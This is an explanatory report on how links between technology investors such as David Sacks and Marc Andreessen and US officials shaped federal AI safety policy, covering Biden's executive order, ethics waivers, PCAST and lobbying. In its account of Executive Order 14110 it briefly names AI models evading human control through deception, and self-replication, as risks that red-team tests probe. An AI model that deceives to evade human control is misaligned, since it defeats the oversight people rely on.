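# How ties between AI industry figures and US officials affect AI safety policy

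## What was federal AI safety policy before 2025, and why did technology investors turn against it?

Since 2024, a group of technology investors and executives has become closely allied with President Donald Trump and his senior officials, and federal policy on artificial intelligence has moved away from binding safety rules. The best-known members are the venture capitalists David Sacks and Marc Andreessen, and Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX and founded the AI company xAI. Some of the group have held government posts, while others have given money or advice or simply share the president's views. Critics say the industry is now writing its own rules. The investors answer that they ended a similar arrangement under President Joe Biden, in which a few large AI companies and their charitable backers had influence with the president.

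### Terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. AI safety regulation means binding rules that aim to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, such as requirements to test models, publish safety plans, undergo audits and report incidents. A company's promise to the White House that it will test its models is not regulation, because nobody can penalise the company if it stops.

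Regulatory capture occurs when policy serves the regulated industry, or part of it, instead of the public. The idea owes most to the economist George Stigler and his 1971 article "The Theory of Economic Regulation". Stigler argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation and benefits from it, whereas many people thought of regulation as something a government did to an industry. A rule that keeps competitors out may be worth millions to each of a handful of firms while costing each customer a few cents, so the firms organise and the customers don't. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let any new trunk airline start since 1938.

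Both sides of the AI dispute allege regulatory capture. Sacks and Andreessen accuse the large AI laboratories of seeking safety rules that smaller rivals could not afford to follow. Safety advocates accuse the investors of capturing the White House to get rid of rules altogether. Stigler's theory of capture fits either charge, since an industry can profit from a rule or from the lack of one.

An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. It relies on powers Congress has already granted and takes effect when the president signs it. The next president can cancel it the same way. A statute has to pass both houses of Congress and lasts until Congress changes it. Congress passed no statute on the safety of frontier models before 2025, so federal policy rested on promises and one executive order. States could still write their own laws. The usual way to stop them is preemption,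 in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject.

A super PAC is a US campaign group that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates. Court rulings in 2010 made such groups possible. In March 2024 the Federal Election Commission relaxed the ban on coordination for door-to-door canvassing, which mattered a good deal to Musk later that year.

### Biden's policy: promises first, then an order

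On May 4, 2023, about five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Vice President Kamala Harris and nine senior officials met the heads of four companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google. President Biden also stopped by. According to the White House (2023), the officials asked the companies to be more open about their systems, let others evaluate them and secure them against attack.

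On July 21, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight written commitments, archived in the policy database AGORA as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The companies agreed to test their systems before release, partly through independent experts, with biological and cyber risks among the priorities. They also agreed to share information about risks with governments and one another, and to guard unreleased model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a trained model. Other commitments covered bug reporting by outsiders, labels for AI-generated content and public reports on what each system can and cannot do. One of the eight was to build AI that helps with problems like cancer and climate change, which the companies were already advertising.

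In September 2023, eight more companies, including Nvidia and Palantir, joined the voluntary commitments. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the commitments a bridge to government action. Such action was needed because the government had no way to enforce the commitments, as the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, objected in *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023).

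Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. It covered civil rights, privacy, consumer protection and the government's own use of AI, and its provisions on frontier models were in section 4. The order's text in the Federal Register (2023) is more specific and narrower than the later dispute over it would suggest.

The central concept in Biden's executive order on AI was the "dual-use foundation model". This meant a model that was trained on broad data, had at least tens of billions of parameters, worked across many contexts, and performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. The order's examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model counted even if its maker had added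 safeguards against such uses.

Biden then used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives presidents powers over industry for the sake of national defense, to impose a duty to report. Within 90 days the Commerce Department was to require companies developing such models, or showing an intent to develop them, to tell the government about:

- their training activities, and how they protected them against sophisticated attackers
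- who held the model weights, and how they secured them
- the results of "red-team" tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm, and what the company had done in response

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, had 270 days to write guidelines for those tests. Until the guidelines existed, companies had to hand over the results of any tests they had run for risks involving biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence operations and self-replication.

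Until the Commerce Department set a better definition, the reporting requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of computing clusters theoretically capable of 10^20 operations a second also had to report. A cluster of that size would take about eleven and a half days at full speed to reach 10^26 operations. By outside estimates, OpenAI had trained GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, with about a fifth of that amount. So when Biden signed the order, no publicly known general-purpose model was over the threshold, and a start-up would have had to spend roughly $100 million on a single training run to cross it.

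Biden's order required companies above the threshold to report, but not to pass any test. It gave no agency the power to block a release and set no score at which a model became too dangerous to sell. It also did not create a licensing system, though Altman had asked Congress for one in May 2023 and Senator Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut was working on one. However, Commerce could change the threshold whenever it chose, and much of what investors feared was further regulation.

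Two days after the signing, the Department of Commerce announced the US AI Safety Institute, which it placed within NIST. The institute could not compel anyone, so it worked by agreement. In August 2024 it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after their release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Commerce also built a safety consortium around the institute. A year after the order, the department counted about 280 members.

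That was roughly all of federal AI safety policy at the end of 2024. Only the reporting duty was regulation under the definition above. Because it was imposed by executive order rather than statute, Trump could rescind it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

### Who had the Biden administration's ear

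The large laboratories openly had good access to federal officials. After the May 2023 meeting, the White House held another one, on cybersecurity, at the companies' request. Biden's order also created an AI Safety and Security Board to advise the Secretary of Homeland Security. Its 22 members, announced in April 2024, included Altman, Amodei, Nadella, Pichai and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, but no venture capital firm had a seat. Officials also met others. Biden met AI researchers in San Francisco in June 2023, Harris met consumer, labor and civil rights leaders in July, and Andreessen attended one of the Senate's closed forums on AI that October. Still, investors in small AI companies would have seen mostly their companies' biggest competitors on the guest lists.

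The more contentious tie was philanthropic funding. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is a grant-maker funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It regards advanced AI as a potential catastrophe and has spent heavily because of that view. It is a central institution in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of the movement's members rank AI among the gravest risks. In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks.

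Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, summarised which government offices had fellows paid by nonprofits. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer's three lieutenants on AI legislation, each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related issue. Senator Richard Blumenthal had one who had come straight from OpenAI. Others worked in the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security and on two congressional committees involved in AI rules. The arrangement was legal under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets nonprofits cover the pay of people on loan to the government.

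Some of Politico's sources feared that the fellows would steer Congress toward distant catastrophes and away from rules that would bind companies now. Other critics saw a clear conflict of interest, because Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic and Open Philanthropy had committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told the Washington Examiner that the AI industry was inserting its own staff into Congress.

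Remco Zwetsloot, director of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, the nonprofit that runs the fellowship, replied in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). He said Horizon takes no policy positions and turns down donors who want a particular policy outcome. Fellows and their host offices choose what to work on. Government struggles to hire technical people, and at a base salary of $105,000 most fellows earned far less than a company would have paid them. Some fellows who came from AI companies were quite critical of their old employers.

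Horizon has since had fellows in nine Republican and six Democratic congressional offices, according to the Washington Examiner, which makes it unlikely to be a purely Democratic operation. The sums were also modest. Open Philanthropy recorded a grant of $2,869,940 for the 2022 class. That year, by Lazzaro's figures, Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying, about 24 times as much, though on all subjects, not only AI.

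Zwetsloot's answer deals well with the suspicion that donors gave orders, but less well with the possibility that the programme attracted people who already thought AI was a large and neglected danger. The programme would not need to tell such fellows what to think, and an office with one expert on a subject will tend to hear about that subject. Some fellows have published essays against heavy regulation, so selection did not produce uniform views, but it probably had some effect.

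The same network also had ties to the White House. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) uses released records to describe how Jason Matheny, then a senior White House official, brought in Ben Buchanan from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Matheny had founded the centre, and Open Philanthropy had given it $97 million between 2019 and 2021. Buchanan later helped shape the limits on selling advanced chips to China, which Anthropic also favoured. The funding link is less direct than this suggests, because Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and the federal government reimbursed it every month. Buchanan told the paper that he followed every ethics rule, answered only to Biden and senior White House staff, and that Trump has used the same law to hire AI experts. The Examiner acknowledges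 that donors often back people who already agree with them.

Matheny left the White House in 2022 to run RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the government. In September 2024 Senator Ted Cruz (2024), the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to him demanding that he explain RAND's part in drafting the order. Cruz relied on Politico's reporting that RAND staff had supplied substantial written drafts, especially for section 4. He added that the order matched all six recommendations that a RAND official, Jeff Alstott, had made to a Senate subcommittee six weeks before the signing. A RAND spokesperson had described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions, though the letter gives only Cruz's unfriendly summary of that statement. But Matheny had told his own staff in October 2023 that RAND's analyses "informed" a coming executive action.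 Cruz was right on the main point, that RAND helped with the order.

Cruz's account of what the order did is less reliable. He wrote that it let officials monitor every company even considering an AI model, and did not mention the 10^26 threshold. He described section 4 as a plan to control speech, though it deals mostly with weapons, hacking and critical infrastructure, with one part covering the labelling of synthetic content. He also called Matheny a current trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, although Matheny had resigned in December 2023.

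Cruz's larger claim was that all this protected established AI companies. However, the Chamber of Commerce, NetChoice and the Software and Information Industry Association all criticised the order, and Amazon, Google and Meta are members of such groups. Researchers and donors who worry about AI plainly influenced the order, but the evidence that it enriched the big laboratories is much weaker.

### The investors' case

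Andreessen had made the investors' accusation before the order was issued. His June 2023 essay, "Why AI Will Save the World", borrowed the economist Bruce Yandle's pairing of "Bootleggers and Baptists" and applied it to Prohibition. The Baptists wanted alcohol banned on principle, while the bootleggers wanted it banned because they would get rich selling it. In AI, Andreessen wrote, the Baptists are the people who sincerely fear the technology, and the bootleggers are chief executives who want a government-approved cartel, protected from competition by start-ups and by open-source models that anyone can download.

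Sacks has also argued that AI companies seek regulation to keep out competitors, most pointedly in October 2025, when he accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture by fear-mongering. The best evidence for this is Altman's request for licences, since the head of the leading company was asking for the kind of barrier to entry that Stigler described. Biden's executive order is much weaker evidence, because it required no licences and imposed no requirements on small developers. Even if the accusation is true, the "Baptists" who sincerely want safety rules may still be right, because a rule that benefits an incumbent can also prevent accidents.

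Technology investors, like the laboratories, have a financial interest in AI policy. Andreessen Horowitz, the firm Andreessen runs with Ben Horowitz, makes its money by owning shares in young companies, many of them in AI. Andreessen is also an accelerationist, meaning he thinks AI should be developed as fast as possible with few restrictions. His "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023 equated slowing AI down with letting people die when AI might have saved them. Someone who believes that would oppose safety regulation even if it cost his firm nothing.

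On July 5, 2024, the two partners published "The Little Tech Agenda", which contrasted start-ups, or "little tech", with large companies that have the lobbyists and lawyers to cope with any rule. They wrote that bad government policy had become the chief threat to start-ups and that they would support or oppose politicians of either party on that basis. AI was one of several issues the agenda raised, along with the treatment of blockchain companies, the blocking of start-up acquisitions, and a proposed tax on unrealized capital gains. Less than two weeks later, they said on their podcast that they were backing Trump.

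In December 2024 Andreessen gave a more dramatic reason. He told the journalist Bari Weiss that he and Horowitz had been appalled by meetings with Biden officials that spring and had decided to support Trump as a result. By his account, the officials said that the government would control AI completely, that two or three large companies would work under its protection, and that funding AI start-ups was pointless. He compared this to the government's classification of whole areas of physics during the Cold War.

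Biden officials have denied that anyone told investors of a plan to protect two or three AI firms. There is no public record of what was said, so the best check is the policy, which fits badly with such a plan. The administration had signed up 15 companies to the voluntary commitments and exempted everyone below a very high threshold. Andreessen may well have heard an official remark loosely on how few companies could afford frontier training, and mistaken a forecast for a plan. That is a guess, but it would explain why each side seems sincere.

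### The road to Trump

Sacks backed Trump before Andreessen and Horowitz declared their support. On June 6, 2024, he held a fundraiser for Trump at his San Francisco home, with tickets from $50,000 to $300,000. It raised about $12 million in a city that votes overwhelmingly Democratic. In July he spoke at the Republican convention. The party's platform, adopted that month, promised to repeal Biden's AI order, which it called dangerous, and to support AI development rooted in free speech and "human flourishing". In December, Trump made Sacks his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency.

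Musk endorsed Trump on July 13, within an hour of the attempt on Trump's life in Pennsylvania. He then spent more than $250 million on the election, most of it through America PAC, a super PAC he had set up. Under the loosened canvassing rule, America PAC took over much of the door-knocking in the swing states. Andreessen and Horowitz each gave $2.5 million to another pro-Trump super PAC. In October, Horowitz announced that he would also give to the campaign of Harris, an old friend who had replaced Biden as the Democratic candidate.

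Trump gained the support of a small number of very rich people with very large audiences, but Silicon Valley as a whole did not shift to him. More than a hundred venture capitalists, including Reid Hoffman and Vinod Khosla, publicly pledged to support Harris that summer. In his letter to Matheny, Cruz cited technology figures' donations to her campaign as evidence of capture.

How much did AI have to do with it? Less than the later story suggests, at least for Sacks and Musk.

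Sacks gave nearly $70,000 to Hillary Clinton's campaign in 2016. By 2022 he was opposing American military aid to Ukraine, paying for the recall of San Francisco school board members, and co-sponsoring a fundraiser for JD Vance's Senate campaign, and he gave more than $1 million to Senate candidates that year. He did all of this before there was any major federal AI policy to oppose. His opposition to political correctness goes back further, to *The Diversity Myth*, the 1995 book about Stanford that he wrote with the investor Peter Thiel. In 2023 he backed Ron DeSantis and raised money for Robert F. Kennedy Jr., and he later supported Trump.

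Musk, the largest donor of the 2024 campaign, said he backed Trump because of illegal immigration, free speech and the burden of regulation on his companies. He was closer to the safety camp on AI, and disagreed about safety regulation with the investors who joined him in backing Trump. He had signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In August 2024, while funding Trump's ground campaign, he supported SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety plans from frontier developers. Andreessen Horowitz was lobbying hard against the bill.

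AI was a real motive for Andreessen and Horowitz, but it was one of several, and their accounts of which mattered most differ. In the July podcast, Andreessen called Biden's proposal to tax the unrealized gains of people worth more than $100 million the final straw, but in December he said it was the AI meetings. The partners thought the tax would destroy their industry, because founders and investors whose wealth is all in shares they can't yet sell would owe tax on money they don't have.

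Crypto regulation was at least as pressing for the firm. It had raised billions of dollars for crypto funds, and the Securities and Exchange Commission under Gary Gensler was suing Coinbase, one of the firm's best-known investments. Trump told a crypto conference in July that he would fire Gensler. Investors also complained about antitrust enforcement, saying that the Federal Trade Commission under Lina Khan had frozen the market for selling start-ups to big companies, which is how most successful start-ups make money for their backers. That complaint did not fit well with supporting Trump, whose running mate, JD Vance, had praised Khan's work.

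Ordinary voters had not asked for the order's repeal. When Biden signed it, a poll by the AI Policy Institute, a group that favours regulation, found that 69% of voters supported the order and 15% opposed it. Among Republicans, 64% supported it.

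## By what routes do investors and executives reach federal decisions?

After the 2024 election, some of Trump's supporters in the technology industry took government jobs, while others kept running their companies and advised him from outside. Officials can draft orders for him to sign, but outside advisers have to persuade him or someone who works for him. Several people use more than one route. Sacks has worked in the White House, co-chaired a presidential council and raised money for a super PAC that supports Trump, all while hosting a podcast.

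### Government posts

Trump announced Sacks as his "AI and crypto czar" on December 5, 2024. "Czar" is an informal title for an adviser who coordinates policy across departments. The job has no legal powers, so its holder's influence depends on access to the president and on drafting what the president signs. In *Trump’s Selection of an “AI Czar” Raises Concerns About Conflicts of Interest* (2024), the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights noted that Sacks would not need Senate confirmation and would apparently stay at Craft Ventures, the venture capital firm he co-founded. He had also launched an AI product that year, a workplace chat app called Glue.

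Four other appointees came from technology companies or the firms that fund them:

- Sriram Krishnan, a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz from 2021 to 2024, was the senior White House policy adviser on AI from January 2025 to June 2026.
- Michael Kratsios directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. He was once chief of staff to Peter Thiel, and later managing director of Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI companies.
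- Scott Kupor, a former managing partner of Andreessen Horowitz, runs the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees the federal workforce.
- Emil Michael, once the chief business officer of Uber, is the under secretary of defense for research and engineering.

Sacks, Krishnan and Kratsios wrote the AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration's main statement of AI policy, so people from the industry were making the policy as well as lobbying for it. But their careers alone don't show where their opinions came from. In May 2018, as an official in Trump's first administration, Kratsios told a group of companies that the government would not regulate AI heavily. He said this three years before he joined Scale AI and six years before Andreessen and Horowitz endorsed Trump. He had already worked for Thiel when he said it, but the view had reached the White House well before his 2025 appointment.

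Kratsios, Kupor and Michael needed Senate confirmation, while Sacks and Krishnan took jobs that did not require it. The Senate confirmed Kratsios by 74 votes to 25, with at least 21 senators from outside the Republican Party in favour.

Both have since left those jobs. On October 4, 2026, Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as AI czar. Clayton is a lawyer and former chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission. He leads a new "Super Intelligence Force", named after Trump's preferred term for AI. Its other members include Kupor, Michael and Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). The group has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and what the government should do about them, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence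 Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. The AI czar is no longer an investor, but two of the group's four named leaders came from the technology industry.

### The 130-day limit

Sacks held his White House job as a special government employee, as did Musk while he led the cost-cutting Department of Government Efficiency in early 2025. Congress created this category for outside experts who help the government briefly, such as scientists on advisory panels. Section 202 of Title 18 of the US Code limits them to 130 days of work in any 365-day period. Because they are temporary, they may keep a private job and its salary. Craft Ventures could therefore pay Sacks while he coordinated federal policy on industries in which it invests. Critics of Biden's AI order had objected to nonprofits paying the salaries of congressional fellows, who had far less authority than Sacks.

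Any day on which the employee does more than trivial official work counts toward the limit. In September 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, and seven other members of Congress wrote to Sacks to ask how many days he had used. They calculated that if he had worked every business day since the inauguration, he would have reached day 130 on July 25 and day 167 by the date of the letter (Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, 2025).

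The White House said it counted only the days on which Sacks worked as czar, and Craft Ventures said he was splitting his weeks between Washington and California to stay under the 130-day limit. That limit is about half the working days in a year, and Sacks had said he wanted to spend half his time in each place. But he could have stayed under it this way only if he did almost no official work in California. Answering emails or taking a few calls there could have turned a private day into a government one, which is why the letter included questions about it.

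There is no public count of the days Sacks worked, so it is impossible to say whether he exceeded the limit. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group fiercely critical of him, notes that special employees largely police themselves and that no mechanism removes those who overstay. Sacks left on March 26, 2026, more than six months after Warren's letter, saying he had used up his days.

### What Sacks sold, what he kept, and the waivers

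The conflict-of-interest statute, Section 208 of Title 18, makes it a crime for an executive branch official to participate personally and substantially in a particular matter that would directly and predictably affect his own finances or those of a firm in which he is a partner. A "particular matter" can be a contract with one company or a rule for a whole industry, but not a policy so broad that it affects a large and varied part of the public. The statute applies to special government employees. Lai and Lowenkron (2024) reported for Bloomberg when Trump appointed Sacks that Sacks would have to stay out of matters that could affect his holdings.

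An official with a conflict of interest can sell the asset, step aside from the decision, or obtain a waiver, which is written permission to work on the matter anyway. To grant a waiver under Section 208(b)(1), the official responsible for the appointment must find that the financial interest is "not so substantial" that it is likely to affect the integrity of the employee's work.

David Warrington, the White House counsel, signed a waiver for Sacks on March 5, 2025, covering "particular matters of general applicability concerning the digital asset industry", as quoted by The Lever, an investigative news outlet. Sacks could therefore help write rules for the crypto industry as a whole, but the wording would not cover a contract or enforcement case involving a single company.

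According to a letter from Warren to the Office of Government Ethics, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), Sacks and Craft Ventures had sold more than $200 million in crypto assets, at least $85 million of which belonged to Sacks personally. Through Craft he kept hard-to-sell shares in private crypto companies. The White House put these at under 3.8% of his total investments and judged that too small to matter.

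That reasoning favours rich officials. For someone with $1 billion invested, 3.8% is $38 million, which most people would regard as a reason to care about a decision. Nobody outside the government could check the percentage when Warren wrote, because the White House had not published Sacks's financial disclosure form.

Sacks received a second waiver, covering AI. He sold his holdings in Amazon, Meta and Musk's xAI, but he and Craft kept more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI, according to Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025). Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, called the documents "sham ethics waivers" and compared them to a presidential pardon issued in advance. Such waivers are routine for special employees, but Clark objected to the breadth of these two and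 to what she saw as a lack of objective analysis.

Sacks replied that the Office of Government Ethics had approved his waivers and found no conflicts among his firm's investments. For crypto at least, the public record supports less than he claimed. Warrington's memorandum said that the White House had consulted the office but that the decision was the White House's, and it did not disclose the office's advice. Trump had fired the office's Senate-confirmed director a month earlier.

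### The New York Times investigation

On November 30, 2025, The New York Times published "Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself and His Friends". Five reporters spent about five months on it. They went through Sacks's financial disclosures and compared how the filings described his investments with how the companies described themselves.

Gizmodo's *438 Reasons to Doubt That David Sacks Should Work* reports the paper's count of 708 technology investments held by Sacks and Craft Ventures, 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. The paper also counted 438 investments in companies that were listed as software or hardware businesses but marketed themselves as AI companies or had AI in their names. Gizmodo adds the 438 to the 449, but the two groups must overlap heavily, since their sum is more than 708. The most likely reading is that most of the AI-linked companies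 were listed in the paperwork under another label, which would have made Sacks's exposure to AI look smaller than it was.

The counts are a crude measure of how much Sacks stood to gain, because they combine his own stakes with his firm's and give a tiny holding the same weight as a large one. "Ties to AI" is also a loose category, since almost every start-up now claims to use AI. Still, with several hundred such companies in the portfolio, any important AI policy he helped write would almost certainly have affected some of them.

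The paper also alleged, according to The Block's *White House AI and crypto czar David Sacks rejects fresh conflict* (2025), that Sacks had pushed to ease limits on exports of advanced chips and had worked on a large sale of AI chips to the United Arab Emirates. It further alleged that he had supported the GENIUS Act, a 2025 law on stablecoins, while a company in his portfolio stood to benefit, and that his government position had raised the profile of his podcast.

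Gizmodo thought the best example was Anduril, a weapons company in Craft's portfolio. The AI Action Plan encouraged the Pentagon to buy from American AI companies, and in September 2025 Anduril announced a $159 million Army contract to develop AI-assisted night vision. An Anduril spokesperson said that the company had been talking to the Army before the plan came out, and that its founder, Palmer Luckey, was the obvious person to design a headset. This is plausible because Luckey made his name building virtual reality headsets. Sacks had an interest in a company that the policy favoured, but that is weak evidence that he had anything to do with the contract.

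Sacks called the article a "nothing burger" made of anecdotes that did not support the headline. Clare Locke, a law firm that specialises in defamation, wrote to the Times for him before publication. The lawyers said he had followed every step the ethics office required and sold the relevant holdings on time. They denied that he had influenced government purchasing and disputed the paper's suggestion that he had worked on AI policy for a period without an AI waiver. A spokesperson for Sacks also denied any conflict. The Times said it stood by its reporting.

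On his podcast, Sacks said that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars of promising investments and that the job had "actually cost me a lot of money". He may well be right, given how much AI companies rose in value after he sold. But that loss doesn't reduce his financial interest in the investments he kept.

Dozens of technology figures, including Marc Benioff of Salesforce, publicly defended David Sacks against the accusations. Sam Altman wrote, "I am grateful we have him," according to the Daily Tribune's *Meet David Sacks* (2025). Altman's company was lobbying on policies that Sacks was drafting, so Altman's praise is weak evidence that the accusations were false.

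### The president's science council

The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) advises the president and has no power to make rules. Presidents since Franklin Roosevelt have appointed similar committees. Trump set up his version by executive order in January 2025, and Sacks was chair by that March. Trump began filling the ordinary seats on March 25, 2026, when the White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors* (2026) named 13 members, with Sacks and Kratsios as co-chairs. The council can have up to 24 members.

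Seven of the 13 PCAST members run, founded or used to run large technology companies: Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Lisa Su of AMD, Michael Dell, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sergey Brin of Google, and Larry Ellison and Safra Catz of Oracle. Marc Andreessen, Fred Ehrsam and David Friedberg are investors. Jacob DeWitte and Bob Mumgaard lead nuclear energy companies. The remaining member, John Martinis, is a Nobel Prize-winning physicist who co-founded a quantum computing company. Jacob Taylor observed in *White House Announces PCAST Members* (2026) that university scientists are nearly absent.

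These people have large financial stakes in AI. R&D World's *All 13 of Trump's first science advisors have a financial stake* (2026) put the combined wealth of Brin, Zuckerberg, Ellison, Dell and Huang at $874 billion. Nvidia's revenue in the previous year was $216 billion, nearly 90% of it from data centres and AI. Oracle has an agreement with OpenAI worth more than $300 billion over five years, and Andreessen's firm owns shares in OpenAI, the French company Mistral and xAI. Some members also do business with one another. For example, DeWitte's company, Oklo, agreed to supply Zuckerberg's company with nuclear power for data centres.

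The claim that all 13 have a stake in AI is fair for 11 of them, but a stretch for Martinis and for Friedberg, whose firm invests mainly in farming and biotechnology.

Unlike Biden's AI Safety and Security Board, Trump's council has three investors and nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic. Huang and Su sat on both. Fortune (2026) noted that Trump left out both Musk and Altman. So the council leans towards companies that sell chips, computing power and electricity rather than representing the AI industry as a whole. These companies gain from more AI development whichever laboratory leads.

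Sacks gave up his White House job the day after that announcement but stayed on as co-chair of the council. In *Trump names David Sacks co-chair of tech advisory council*, Fox Business quoted a senior adviser to the president as saying that Sacks would "always be" Trump's AI and crypto czar. Clayton now holds that title, but Sacks has largely kept his influence. In May 2026, two months after leaving the White House, he was among those who warned Trump against a planned government review of new AI models.

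### Calls, lunches and gifts

Trump also talks directly to executives. In mid-September 2026, he phoned Huang during an on-stage interview at a conference run by Sacks's podcast. Huang took the call in front of the audience, and Trump told them that fears of an AI catastrophe were a "hoax" (Basu 2026, *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda*). Most such calls are private. Federal law requires formal bodies like PCAST to announce their meetings and open most of them to the public, but no similar rule covers conversations between the president and a chief executive.

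On September 29, 2026, Trump hosted a White House lunch for technology executives, including Huang, Zuckerberg, Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. He then took questions on the driveway for about half an hour with the executives standing behind him, according to a Reuters report carried by The Standard. That day he and the companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary safety agreement. Amodei was included even though he has publicly disagreed with the administration over safety rules, which suggests that critics can get this kind of access if their companies are important enough.

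Kush Desai, a White House spokesperson, told Basu that Trump listens to many kinds of experts and that his "open line of communication with tech leaders" was a major reason America's lead in technology had grown. The second claim is hard to test because American companies also have more money and better chips than their rivals. Other people also have access to the president. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, wants a pause in the race to build superintelligence, and in late 2025 he lobbied against Sacks's policies at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club.

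Some of those who meet Trump also give money to support him. In the 2026 election cycle an individual could give a candidate for Congress $3,500 per election, but could give a super PAC any amount. Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave a combined $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., the main super PAC aligned with Trump. Reuters found AI executives and investors among MAGA Inc.'s largest individual donors that year. The Constitution bars Trump from being elected again, but the money can help candidates he supports, and giving it is a very visible way for donors to show that they are on his side.

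Warren wrote that Sacks, while an official, was reportedly co-hosting a dinner in May 2025 for people in the crypto industry, at $1.5 million a person, to benefit a super PAC aligned with Trump. Two months earlier, he had received the waiver that let him work on crypto policy.

Companies have also helped pay for government events. The programme for the launch of a new federal AI tool, held on the same day as the September lunch, listed Google, SpaceX, Meta and the venture firm 8VC as sponsors.

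None of this proves that a donor bought a decision, and the public record contains no such exchange. Brockman's gift was personal, and OpenAI had other reasons to expect a hearing, as one of the world's most important AI companies. The gifts probably make it easier for donors to get their calls returned, which is useful even if the president then makes up his own mind.

### The "All-In" podcast

Sacks hosts "All-In" with fellow technology investors Friedberg, Chamath Palihapitiya and Jason Calacanis. They talk about business, technology and politics for a large audience, and Trump was a guest in 2024. Sacks continued to co-host it while he worked at the White House, and used it to respond to The New York Times.

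Basu argues that the show now supplies the White House with ideas and people. Two of the four hosts are on the president's science council. Palihapitiya's name came up for the job of AI czar before Trump chose Clayton. Brad Gerstner, an investor who often fills in as a host, helped devise "Trump Accounts", the government-backed investment accounts for children. Trump's original AI agenda, which Sacks helped build, closely resembles the show's outlook. It treats China as the main danger and regulation as an obstacle, and gives much less weight to the risk of catastrophe.

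The podcast helps the accelerationists agree quickly on a shared message. In September 2026, after warnings from former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon caused alarm in Washington, the hosts spent much of their next episode portraying the reaction as an organised campaign by "doomers". Three days later, Trump made his "hoax" remark at the hosts' conference.

The timing suggests a shared outlook more strongly than it suggests that one party took the idea from the other. Trump may have formed his opinion himself or picked it up from anyone he talks to. The network also does not always get its way. Trump chose Clayton over Palihapitiya. Calacanis shares his co-hosts' enthusiasm for AI but often criticises the president over Iran and inflation.

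### What the executives want

The people who have access to Trump want different things, and their differences usually follow their businesses.

On state AI laws, Andreessen has sided with some of the companies he accused of wanting a cartel. OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz lobbied for months for what became Trump's December 2025 order against state rules. Andreessen called a patchwork of 50 state laws "a startup killer", and Sacks said the country needed a single federal framework. Anthropic took the opposite position and in September 2025 endorsed SB 53, California's law on safety at frontier AI companies.

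Investors and executives divide along different lines over chip exports. Nvidia earns more if it can sell freely, and in May 2025 Huang called American export controls on China a failure. Sacks took a similar position, and the law firm Mintz (2025) described him and the White House as pushing back against efforts in Congress to restrict chip sales to China. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese laboratories for customers, has long wanted tighter controls. Amodei presents this as a matter of national security, and he may be sincere, but tighter controls would also benefit his company.

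By September 2026 Altman and Amodei were both warning about AI's dangers and discussing a slowdown. KUNR reported that Sacks supported the idea, though his words read more like a dare. He told technology leaders to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission", which leaves the choice to the companies and excludes the government. At the September lunch, Zuckerberg spoke of "robust internal controls", which the companies would also run themselves.

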